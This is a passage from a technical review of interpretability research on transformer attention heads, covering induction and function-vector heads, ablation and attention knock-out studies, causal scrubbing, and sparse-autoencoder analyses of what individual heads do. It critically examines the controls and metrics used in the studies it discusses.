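With the 31 selected heads ablated, Llama does little better than guessing on the repeated letters, while ablating 31 random heads lowers its score by 11.6 points. The second row shows that an easy task can hide the effect of ablation. Ablating the top 1% of heads lowers the score by only 3.2 points when the intact model is almost always right, but by 11.0 points on the same task with five examples, where the intact model scores 83.1%.

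Crosbie and Shutova also used standard language tasks, and measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none. On a task of telling subjective from objective sentences, ablating the top 1% of heads in Llama reduced this benefit by 63.8%, compared with 11.8% for random heads. On classifying the sentiment of film reviews, the reduction was 113%, so the ablated model did worse with ten examples than with none. On every task where examples had helped Llama, except a hate-speech dataset, the ablation hurt accuracy more with examples than without them, which suggests that it mainly damaged the model's use of the examples.

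### Blocking the pattern itself

Ablation removes everything a head does, so it can't show that the induction pattern is the part that matters. Attention knock-out is more specific because it sets only the scores of chosen entries to −∞ before the softmax, so the head can't attend to those positions. Suppose a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the induction target, 0.3 on the first token and 0.1 on a comma. Knocking out the target raises the first token's weight to 0.75 and the comma's to 0.25.

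Crosbie and Shutova blocked each token from attending to any token that had directly followed an earlier token of the same category. At a fruit, for example, the head could no longer attend to the animals that had followed earlier fruits. At a colon, it could no longer attend to the labels that had followed earlier colons. (Their printed formula has the row and column the wrong way round and would block only entries that the causal mask already blocks.)

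In Llama, blocking these entries in the top 3% of heads lowered accuracy on the repeated letters from 91.3% to 58.7%, almost as much as removing the heads did. On the word pairs with ten examples, blocking the entries lowered accuracy by 17.2 points, compared with 30.0 for removing the heads. The heads therefore seem to contribute something beyond the blocked pattern on that task.

In InternLM2, accuracy on the repeated letters fell to 61.2% after the knock-out, compared with 72.5% after ablation of the heads. Crosbie and Shutova take this as a sign of how much the heads depend on the pattern. But the softmax moves the blocked attention to other positions, so the head may write misleading content, whereas a mean-ablated head writes only its average output. Their main results don't include a control that blocks the same amount of attention to other positions in the same heads, which would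 help to separate these explanations.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, did the reverse and inserted attention patterns into a model that lacked them. They used Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with each size trained from ten random starting values. For a given prompt, they found the first saved checkpoint at which a model gave the correct answer. They then ran the previous checkpoint, replacing some of its attention patterns with those from the later checkpoint.

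Replacing the patterns of up to 16 heads recovered much of the difference in the probability of the correct answer. All the model weights came from the earlier checkpoint, so the improvement must have come from where the heads attended. It grew as more heads' patterns were replaced, which suggests that no single head was responsible. However, Baherwani and colleagues picked the heads with the largest effects on one prompt and tested them on that same prompt, so replacing those heads' patterns might help less on other prompts.

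### Function-vector heads

Heads with high induction scores may also matter for another reason. A function-vector head writes a vector that represents the task that the examples demonstrate, such as capitalising a word. Yin and Steinhardt compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They calculated a function-vector score for every head as follows:

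1. Average the head's output over prompts whose examples demonstrate the task correctly.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer demonstrate the task.
3. Insert the average output while the model reads a shuffled prompt, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The choice of reference texts for mean ablation also matters here, because an average over prompts for a single task contains the vector that the ablation should remove. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over many tasks instead.

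A study of 12 models classified the top 2% of heads by induction score as induction heads, and the top 2% by function-vector score as function-vector heads. In seven of the models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. But in most models, heads of each type were at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other type's score. If a researcher ablates more than the top few heads on one score, the ablated set will probably include some heads of the other type.

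To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads in order of induction score but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this reduced few-shot accuracy about as little as ablating random heads did. When they ablated function-vector heads and spared the top induction heads, accuracy still fell substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

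The ranking was different when the measure was the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads had a larger effect than ablating function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models grew. This helps reconcile the results with those of Olsson and colleagues.

It doesn't account for the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who also measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the damage in earlier ablation studies came from induction heads that behave like function-vector heads. This could explain part of the effect, but the tasks also differ. Labelling letter sequences as "Foo" or "Bar" may depend more on finding and copying earlier labels than capitalising a word does. Repeating the letter tasks with induction heads ablated but function-vector heads left intact would be a direct test.

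Sparing only the top 2% of heads by induction score leaves some overlap. A head at the 95th percentile for induction would rank about 51st of 1,024, so it could still be among the ablated function-vector heads, and losing its induction behaviour may have added to the damage. This overlap doesn't explain why ablating the induction heads had so little effect.

In training checkpoints from seven Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, and these scores fell as their function-vector scores rose. A diagonal test at the end of training would therefore miss some heads that it would have found earlier.

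### Changing the scores through the training data

Another way to test whether induction heads matter is to change how strongly they develop during training. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, Sabry and Belz inserted snippets into the training text of some models. Each snippet consisted of 20 random tokens, a separator and the same tokens again. Other models were trained on snippets with the second half in reverse order, or on a mixture of both kinds. At the start of training, a snippet preceded half of the text samples, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size were trained with the same amount of computation.

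Training on repeated snippets had the intended effect mainly in the smaller models. Induction heads appeared about three layers earlier than with unaltered data in the 130-million-parameter model, and about two layers earlier in the 500-million-parameter model. At one billion parameters, the model trained on unaltered data had higher early peaks and 12 heads with a positive induction score, compared with six in the model trained on repeated snippets. The abstract's claim that the method "reliably increases induction-head activity" is therefore too strong.

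Few-shot performance didn't consistently improve. On 14 standard benchmarks, the best altered models of the three sizes averaged 22.5, 23.9 and 24.3, compared with 22.7, 23.6 and 24.2 for the unaltered models. On 19 simpler tasks from the collection that Yin and Steinhardt also used, the unaltered model was clearly the best at a billion parameters. Some of its advantage may come from having been trained on more natural text, because the snippets took up part of the altered models' training budget.

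Sabry and Belz then ablated the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores in each layer, which in practice means one head per layer. The table shows the relative change in performance on the simpler tasks. The first number in each cell is for ablating the selected heads, and the second is for ablating equally many random heads.

| Training text | 130 million parameters | 500 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
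|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | −22.6% / +17.0% | −14.6% / −4.2% | −19.5% / −4.0% |
| Repeated snippets | −4.9% / +7.3% | −10.3% / +3.8% | −14.5% / −2.6% |
| Reversed snippets | −5.3% / +5.3% | −8.3% / −1.2% | −12.9% / +0.7% |
| Mixture | −19.2% / 0.0% | −12.5% / 0.0% | −8.7% / −4.0% |

Ablating the selected heads hurt the unaltered model most at every size. Sabry and Belz conclude that natural text concentrates induction in a few heads that the model depends on, while the snippets spread it over more heads that can replace one another.

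The controls weaken this conclusion. At 500 million parameters, removing the selected heads did 10.4 points more damage than removing random ones in the unaltered model, but 14.1 points more in the model trained on repeated snippets. Removing random heads from the smallest unaltered model improved its performance by 17%, so the measurements are noisy. Only three of the 12 selected heads in that model had a positive induction score, so most of them were not induction heads.

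*Mechanistic Data Attribution* reports a closer link between induction heads and in-context learning. The researchers estimated which training samples most affected an induction head's score in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters, then retrained the models with up to 10% of the samples removed or duplicated. Removing the influential samples made induction heads form later, and duplicating those samples made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random samples had no such effect. In-context learning rose and fell with the induction scores.

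But this study measured in-context learning by the drop in loss, as Olsson and colleagues did, rather than by few-shot accuracy, so its results are compatible with those of Sabry and Belz. The influential samples were also highly repetitive, often LaTeX or XML code, and may have taught the models other ways of using earlier text.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned four language models and also found that the layers whose attention patterns changed most were not those with the most components that mattered for the task. They estimated importance from gradients, then tested the selected connections by replacing their signals with signals from corrupted inputs. This did much more damage than doing the same to an equal number of random connections.

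### The indirect-object circuit in other models

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Kevin Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a circuit in GPT-2 Small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Name-mover heads in late layers attend from the last word to "Mary" and copy the name. S-inhibition heads attend to "John", the subject, and make the model less likely to repeat it. The circuit also includes previous-token, duplicate-token and induction heads.

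In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, a single-author preprint, Xu looked for heads with these attention patterns in three models. Pythia 1B completes 90.4% of such sentences correctly, OLMo 1B 87.8%, and OLMoE 58.6%. Three other tasks involve choosing a later year to complete a phrase such as "lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", continuing an ordered series, and recalling which of two people lives in which city.

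The table shows the percentage-point change in accuracy after ablating the heads with each pattern. Brackets give the mean and standard deviation for ten matched-random draws, where Xu reports them.

| Task and pattern | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, previous token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Indirect object, induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Indirect object, name mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
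| Indirect object, S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Later year, attention to the first year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Ordered series, attention to the latest item | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

On the indirect-object task, the heads whose ablation does the most harm have a different pattern in each model. Ablating the previous-token heads nearly eliminates Pythia's ability to do the task, but raises accuracy in the other two models. The pattern that best fits the task can also be irrelevant, as the name-mover pattern is in Pythia. Xu concludes that researchers need to identify the circuit separately in each model.

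The gain of 7 points in Pythia is only about one standard deviation above the random draws, so it may be due to chance. Xu's test for name movers is also loose. It divides the attention on the indirect object by the attention on the subject, without requiring a minimum weight on either. A head that puts 0.02 of its attention on "Mary" and 0.001 on "John" would score 20, as high as the top head in Pythia. The test also doesn't check whether the head copies the name, so some of the selected heads may not be name movers.

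The largest effect in the table, −82 points, has no ten-draw control and needs the same check as the others. Xu describes its advantage over random heads as infinite, which implies that a control caused no drop. But these previous-token heads are in layers where one random draw of heads lowered Pythia's score on the ordered series by 73 points.

Xu summarises the comparisons as ratios, which can mislead when the control's mean is close to zero. The ratio is 34 for name movers in OLMoE and 7.4 for S-inhibition heads in Pythia, but the two effects are about equally distinct from chance, at 3.4 and 3.9 standard deviations of the control. For name movers in OLMo, the figure is only 0.8 standard deviations.

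Before the ablation, OLMoE already preferred the indirect object to the subject in 99.6% of the sentences, so its gain of 26 points probably didn't come from choosing better between the names. In most of its original errors, some other word ranked above both names, so the ablation must mainly have lowered the scores of such words.

Xu also reports that "GPT-2 124M" fails the task, ranking the correct name first in only 13% of the sentences. Wang and colleagues found their circuit in OpenAI's GPT-2 Small, which is the same size, but Xu may have tested a different model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists "GPT-2 124M" as a model trained on different web text with nanoGPT, a public reimplementation. If Xu used that model for this test, its failure is not evidence against the circuit in GPT-2 Small.

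### When other heads take over

Even if ablating a head has little or no effect, the model may still use that head when it is present. Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 Small, which take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated. For example, if head A normally adds 4 to the correct logit, and head B adds 3 only when A is ablated, then ablating A lowers the logit by only 1.

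| Heads ablated | A adds | B adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| A | – | 3 | 3 |
| B | 4 | – | 4 |
| Both | – | – | 0 |

Ablating head A alone lowers the logit by 1 and ablating head B alone doesn't change it, but ablating both lowers it by 4. Separate ablations therefore understate the heads' combined effect. Comparing A's ablation with its direct contribution exposes the problem, since A adds 4 to the logit in the intact model but ablating it lowers the logit by only 1. Measuring the other heads' contributions again after ablating A would then identify B as the backup.

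Xu's results for Pythia look like a case of this kind. Ablating the heads with the name-mover pattern raised accuracy by 7 points, and ablating the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 33. Ablating both groups lowered it by 53 points, about twice the 26-point drop expected if the two effects added up. The average lead of the correct name changed from 4.00 logits to −0.47, so the wrong name now had the higher logit on average. The heads with the name-mover pattern therefore seem to matter, but only when the S-inhibition heads are missing.

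MLPs, as well as other heads, may compensate when a head is ablated. Olsson and colleagues suggest that an MLP might normally use the outputs of two heads but work reasonably well with just one. Keeping all attention patterns fixed during an ablation prevents later heads from compensating by attending elsewhere, but it doesn't prevent MLPs from compensating.

Ablating heads together can also hide effects, because some heads may help while others interfere. Xu selected five heads in OLMo for the task of recalling who lives where, and ablated them one at a time. Ablating three of the heads lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points, ablating another raised it by 13, and ablating the fifth had almost no effect. Xu therefore recommends ablating each head separately, and states that the effect of a group is roughly the sum of the individual effects.

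Another of Xu's results contradicts this. In Pythia, removing any one of the five heads selected for the same task raised accuracy by at least 13 points, so the five separate gains add up to at least 65 points. Removing all five together raised it by 37.4 points, from 49.0% to 86.4%. Four of the five were mainly sink heads. When Xu excluded sink heads and selected five others, removing those lowered accuracy by 16.2 points. The same filter failed in OLMo, where the heads that helped with the task were mostly classed as sinks.

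Testing every combination of heads is rarely possible, because a shortlist of just 31 has 465 pairs and more than two billion subsets. A practical compromise is to ablate each head alone, then remove the heads one by one in order of score without restoring them, and examine more closely any head whose removal has a much larger effect once others are gone.

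## Describing everything a head does

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head for some task, but not what else the head does or whether it works the way its label suggests. The label "induction head" is especially ambiguous because it has two definitions, as Variengien points out in *Some common confusion about induction heads*. Elhage and colleagues defined it by its mechanism, a circuit of two heads in different layers, while Olsson and colleagues defined it by its behaviour, prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens.

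A head that uses the two-head mechanism shows the behaviour, but a head can show the behaviour without using that mechanism. For example, a head deep inside a large model can score high by matching several tokens, by using copied positions or by combining the outputs of many earlier heads. Variengien reports that many people nevertheless believe researchers have worked out the mechanism of induction heads in large models. Some of the confusion comes from texts that introduce induction heads as a circuit and then say that they may account for most in-context learning. The circuit comes from toy models, while the claim about in-context learning is about heads selected by their behaviour.

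Behaviour on random tokens also doesn't reliably predict behaviour on ordinary text. A head that normally does something more complicated may fall back on induction when repetition is the only pattern it can use. In GPT-2 Small, two name movers from the indirect-object circuit, heads 9.6 and 9.9 (heads 6 and 9 in layer 9, counting from 0), are in the top 10% for both prefix matching and copying. Two of the circuit's induction heads, 5.5 and 6.9, are too. In that circuit, the induction heads send their output to the S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend. The induction heads don't supply the answer by copying it.

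A head with a low induction score can still depend on earlier text. Variengien and colleagues replaced the distant part of a head's input with unrelated text and measured how much the model's loss rose. Some heads in GPT-2 Small depended heavily on distant text despite low induction scores, but it is unclear what these heads do.

### Testing a mechanism by resampling

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method for testing a proposed mechanism. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. The method works as follows:

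1. Write the model's computation as a graph. State which parts matter for the behaviour and what property of the text each of them represents.
2. Choose a text and work backwards from the output. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, substitute its value on a random other text.
3. For each part that supposedly matters, substitute its value on another text with the same property, then treat that part's inputs in the same way.
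4. Repeat this for many texts and compare the average loss with that of the intact model.

If the hypothesis is right, the substitutions remove nothing the model needs. For example, if a previous-token head's output at some position matters only because it identifies the preceding token, "James", then the head's output from any other text with "James" in the same place should work equally well.

Redwood Research prefers resampling to zero or mean ablation because the hypothesis is only that a part carries no relevant information about this text, not that the model could do without the part. Using the part's output from another text keeps the output's normal size and variation but breaks its connection with the correct answer.

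The researchers applied the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs, with eight heads per layer. They measured the loss only after tokens for which induction is often useful. The intact model had a loss of 0.160, which rose to 0.213 when both induction heads ran on unrelated text. If *L* is the loss under a hypothesis, the share of loss recovered is

$$\frac{0.213 - L}{0.213 - 0.160}$$

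The simple hypothesis is that the query depends only on the current token, the key only on what the previous-token head writes, and the value only on the token at the attended position. The table shows the percentage recovered when the researchers restricted each input alone and all three together.

| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hypothesis | 51 | 79 | 90 | 35 |
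| Adds the average attention of all first-layer heads to the current or previous token | 76 | 86 | 97 | 62 |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three positions | 87 | 91 | 97 | 76 |
| Also leaves the previous-token head and some other first-layer heads unrestricted | 98 | 97 | 97 | 91 |
| Treats three of those heads as always attending to the current token, and restricts the previous-token head again | 97 | 91 | 97 | 86 |
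| Adds some exceptions to the previous-token rule | 97 | 94 | 97 | 89 |

In every row, the last figure is within two points of the product of the other three. In the first row, for example, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 is 0.36. Testing the parts separately would therefore make a hypothesis look much better than it is. If the same relationship held elsewhere, three parts that each recovered 90% would recover only about 73% together.

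The three heads in the fifth row also show how a diagonal score can mislead. They attend from a token such as "Democratic" to all its occurrences in the text. In this model's first layer, a value depends on the token but not its position, so every occurrence supplies the same vector. The heads would get a substantial duplicate-token score, but their output is almost the same as if they attended only to the current token.

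The previous-token head doesn't follow its rule strictly either. The tokenizer splits the curly apostrophe in "I've" into two tokens, and the head skips both to attend from "ve" to "I".

### Reading the share of loss recovered

The share can be negative or above 100%, so it isn't a fraction despite its name. It also depends on how specific the hypothesis is. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters recovers 100% but explains nothing. The hypothesis in the fourth row of the table recovers more than the one in the fifth only because it leaves several heads running as normal.

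A false or incomplete hypothesis can also get a high share. Causal scrubbing can't distinguish two properties that always occur together in the data. A model may also use a rule of thumb and have a separate circuit that suppresses it where it doesn't apply. On texts where the rule applies, the suppressing circuit only does harm, so a hypothesis that leaves the circuit out may overestimate how much the rule contributes and seem complete when it isn't.

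Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, commented a few months after publication that he didn't really know what the numbers meant. A low share might mean that an explanation is basically wrong, or that it is mostly right but leaves out minor factors. He suggested testing whether explanations are useful, for example whether they help people construct inputs that make the model fail. In a later review, he still considered the metric the most reasonable one available, but wrote that the team had stopped working on interpretability because of the negative results.

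For induction heads, 35% is low enough to reject the simple hypothesis as a full account, though the two-head mechanism may still be present. Variengien thinks it is probably the best description that allows only one path each for the query, key and value, but is unsure whether it is mostly true or only a small part of what these heads do.

The method can take a lot of compute, because it treats a part separately for every path from that part to the output. In the worst case, the compute needed grows exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. When Redwood Research tested its final hypothesis about a small model that checks whether parentheses balance, a single run combined up to 51 different inputs. The researcher also has to think of the hypothesis first, which is hard when nobody knows what a head does.

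### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Sparse autoencoders can suggest hypotheses about what a head does. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Training penalises it for using many directions at once. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognisable, such as "this sentence is a question".

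Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained one for each layer of GPT-2 Small. They joined the outputs of a layer's 12 heads, before multiplication by $W_O$, into a single vector *z* with 768 entries. The autoencoder approximates it as

$$z = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature *i*, $f_i$ is how active the feature is, *b* is a constant and ε is the part the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Each direction consists of 12 slices, one per head. The length of a head's slice, divided by the sum of all 12 lengths, estimates that head's share of the feature. An even split would give each head 0.083. Head 9's share of one feature in layer 7 was 0.49, so that head was probably the feature's main source.

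For each of the 144 heads, one researcher examined the ten features with the highest shares, looking at texts that strongly activated each feature and the logits it raised. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two groups of features. Kissane and colleagues conclude that about 90% of the heads do at least two different things.

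The researchers reported an ablation check for only one of the 130 heads, head 10.2. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also completes the random characters at the end of web links. On texts made up for each task, ablating this head raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer, which is good evidence that it has both roles.

The 90% also depends on how broadly one defines a role. All ten features of head 5.10 respond to the topic of a text and raise the logits of related words. The researcher counted several roles because some of the topics were unrelated, but one could equally count a single role, tracking topics. A head whose ten listed features are related may also have other roles that the list doesn't show.

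The labels mostly agreed with earlier work, even though the researcher usually didn't know which heads others had studied. All ten features of head 6.9 were induction features, and all ten of head 4.11 matched its known role as a previous-token head. The survey also found two known duplicate-token heads and two of the three known induction heads in layers 5 and 6. Some heads from the indirect-object circuit showed no features related to that task, possibly because their role in the circuit isn't their main one.

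### Differences between two induction heads

The features also suggested a difference between heads 5.1 and 5.5. Head 5.1's features tended to respond only when at least two tokens matched, as in A B C … A B, where C comes next. To test this without the autoencoder, Kissane and colleagues varied the number of matching tokens in random sequences. Head 5.1's induction score was below 0.3 for one matching token and above 0.7 for longer matches, while head 5.5 scored 0.7 with only one matching token.

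They then took examples of longer matches from ordinary text and changed a token so that only one token still matched. Head 5.1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5's was still 0.43.

The usual diagonal test doesn't show this difference. When a block of distinct random tokens appears twice, every token in the second copy except the first ends a match at least two tokens long. With blocks of 50 tokens, 49 of the 50 rows therefore involve these longer matches, so both heads can score high. A sequence of random tokens in which only single tokens repeat would separate the two heads.

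Another experiment examined what the layers with induction heads contribute to the indirect-object circuit. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that the circuit's induction heads pass on a signal about the position of the repeated name, but had not determined what the signal was. In sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store, the features responded to whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after the word "and".

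Kissane and colleagues replaced the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from other prompts. These prompts had different names, extra text and different distances between the names, but the repeated name was on the same side of "and". Relative to zero ablation, the model kept 93% of its preference for the right name. When the outputs came from prompts that differed only in having "alongside" instead of "and", it kept 43%. They replaced the attention outputs of whole layers, so heads other than the induction heads may carry part of this signal.

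The autoencoders leave a good deal unexplained. When the researchers put the reconstructed vectors back into GPT-2 Small, they recovered between 76% and 99% of the loss, depending on the layer. These figures use zero ablation as the baseline, so they aren't comparable with causal scrubbing figures. In samples of only 30 features per layer, the researchers judged between 60% and 97% to be interpretable.

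### Counting the roles of one head

Luger and colleagues found a clearer example of a head with several roles in an early layer of Claude Haiku 3.5. Earlier work had found that this head helps measure the width of a line by attending from one line break to the previous one. On a broad range of text, it also attends between the pieces of long words, such as from "ability" to "interpret". In years such as 1776, which the tokenizer splits after the first digit, it attends from "776" to "1". The queries, keys and outputs for these three behaviours form separate clusters, which supports counting them as different roles.

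A head with a clear role can still have unexpected limits. When the researchers tried each year from 1000 to 1999 in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986. They had assumed that it treated all these years alike.

Luger and colleagues studied a head in a middle layer that selects the right option in multiple-choice questions. It also helps with classifying sentiment and with dialogue between two speakers. In each case, it attends to content that the model has marked as relevant and copies it, but the features involved differ. They think the head probably has one general role, though they aren't fully convinced. The survey of GPT-2 Small might well have counted several roles for a head like this.

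### Features that several heads carry together

Sometimes a head isn't the right unit at all. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied "attention superposition", in which several heads carry one feature together. Suppose two heads divide their attention as follows, and their OV circuits write the same feature with opposite signs:

| | Earlier occurrence | Induction target | First token |
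|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Head 2 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Head 1 minus head 2 | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

If the feature is absent at the first token, the two heads together move it only from the induction target. Neither head's attention pattern shows this on its own, because head 1 looks like a mixture of an induction head and a duplicate-token head, and head 2 looks mostly like a sink head.

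To look for such combinations, the researchers trained a "multitoken transcoder", a network that imitates an attention layer using 100,000 features. Each feature has its own attention pattern, a weighted sum of the patterns of the layer's heads:

$$A^{\text{feature}} = \sum_h c_h A^{(h)}$$

The weights $c_h$ can be negative. For comparison, the researchers trained a version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and more of its features attended between tokens that seemed unrelated.

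The researchers regard this as moderate evidence that features are spread over heads. The restricted version might also have been harder to train, which could account for some of the difference. Induction was a partial exception, since the induction features relied mainly on heads they already knew were induction heads.

Jermyn and colleagues also trained a single sparse autoencoder on the value vectors of two layers, which they chose because those layers contained the clearest induction heads. It needed about half as many active features as two separate autoencoders with the same error. They take this as significant evidence that features extend across layers. But the residual stream carries the same information from layer to layer, so a joint autoencoder could need fewer features even if the heads in the two layers did unrelated things. The researchers present all these results as preliminary.

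Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, found that many heads take part in even a simple repetition. They gave Claude Haiku 3.5 a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". To make it predict other names for aunts instead, they had to suppress a feature for names of aunts and uncles in the keys of roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. When they kept the other heads' attention patterns fixed, they needed fewer than half as many heads, probably because some later heads otherwise compensate.

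A single head can still have a large effect. Some heads in the same model respond when a statement such as "a banana is yellow" is plausible, and others respond when it isn't. Increasing the output of one of these heads could change the model's answer from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. The same heads also helped check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

### Explaining why a head attends where it does

The autoencoders and transcoders describe what heads move but take their attention patterns as given. To explain the patterns, Kamath and colleagues write the vectors at the reading position *i* and the source position *j* as sums of features. Leaving out scaling, constants and errors, the attention score becomes

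$$\text{score}(i,j) \approx \sum_{a,b} f_a(i)\, f_b(j)\; d_a^{\top} W_Q^{\top} W_K\, d_b$$

Each term is one feature pair's contribution. Luger and colleagues used the same kind of split for the head that responds to rhyme. When the text mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later ends in "Aunt Mary", one important pair matches "Mary" with "the token after Mary", as in ordinary induction. Another pair matches features for names of aunts and uncles at both positions.

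This method explains the scores but not the weights, because a position's weight also depends on the scores of the other positions. The features also leave part of the model's activity unexplained, and this error can hide the step of interest. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the researchers found that heads attended to the option with a "correct answer" feature. They couldn't fully trace how the model had worked out which answer was correct, because the relevant input from other tokens was in the error term. They label the heads only by their role in the prompt they studied, and expect the heads to have other roles elsewhere.

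Jermyn and colleagues tried to learn a small set of matching query and key features that would reproduce a head's whole attention pattern. With the simplest kind of feature, they couldn't closely match the original patterns without using too many features. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the match, and adding features of other kinds barely improved it. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) still describes a lack of tools for explaining why a model attends to a particular token. It proposes splitting the space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, and reports such parts for categories of meaning.

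Luger and colleagues partly described a head that attends between place names. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one city is foreign. In 98% of these sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any other city. This pattern was much harder to recognise in ordinary text. For example, in a passage about Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a", with a weight of 0.87.

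An earlier head had written features related to Zambia at that "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08, as the rule predicts. But some of the head's other examples didn't involve places, and the researchers believe they have explained only part of what the head does.
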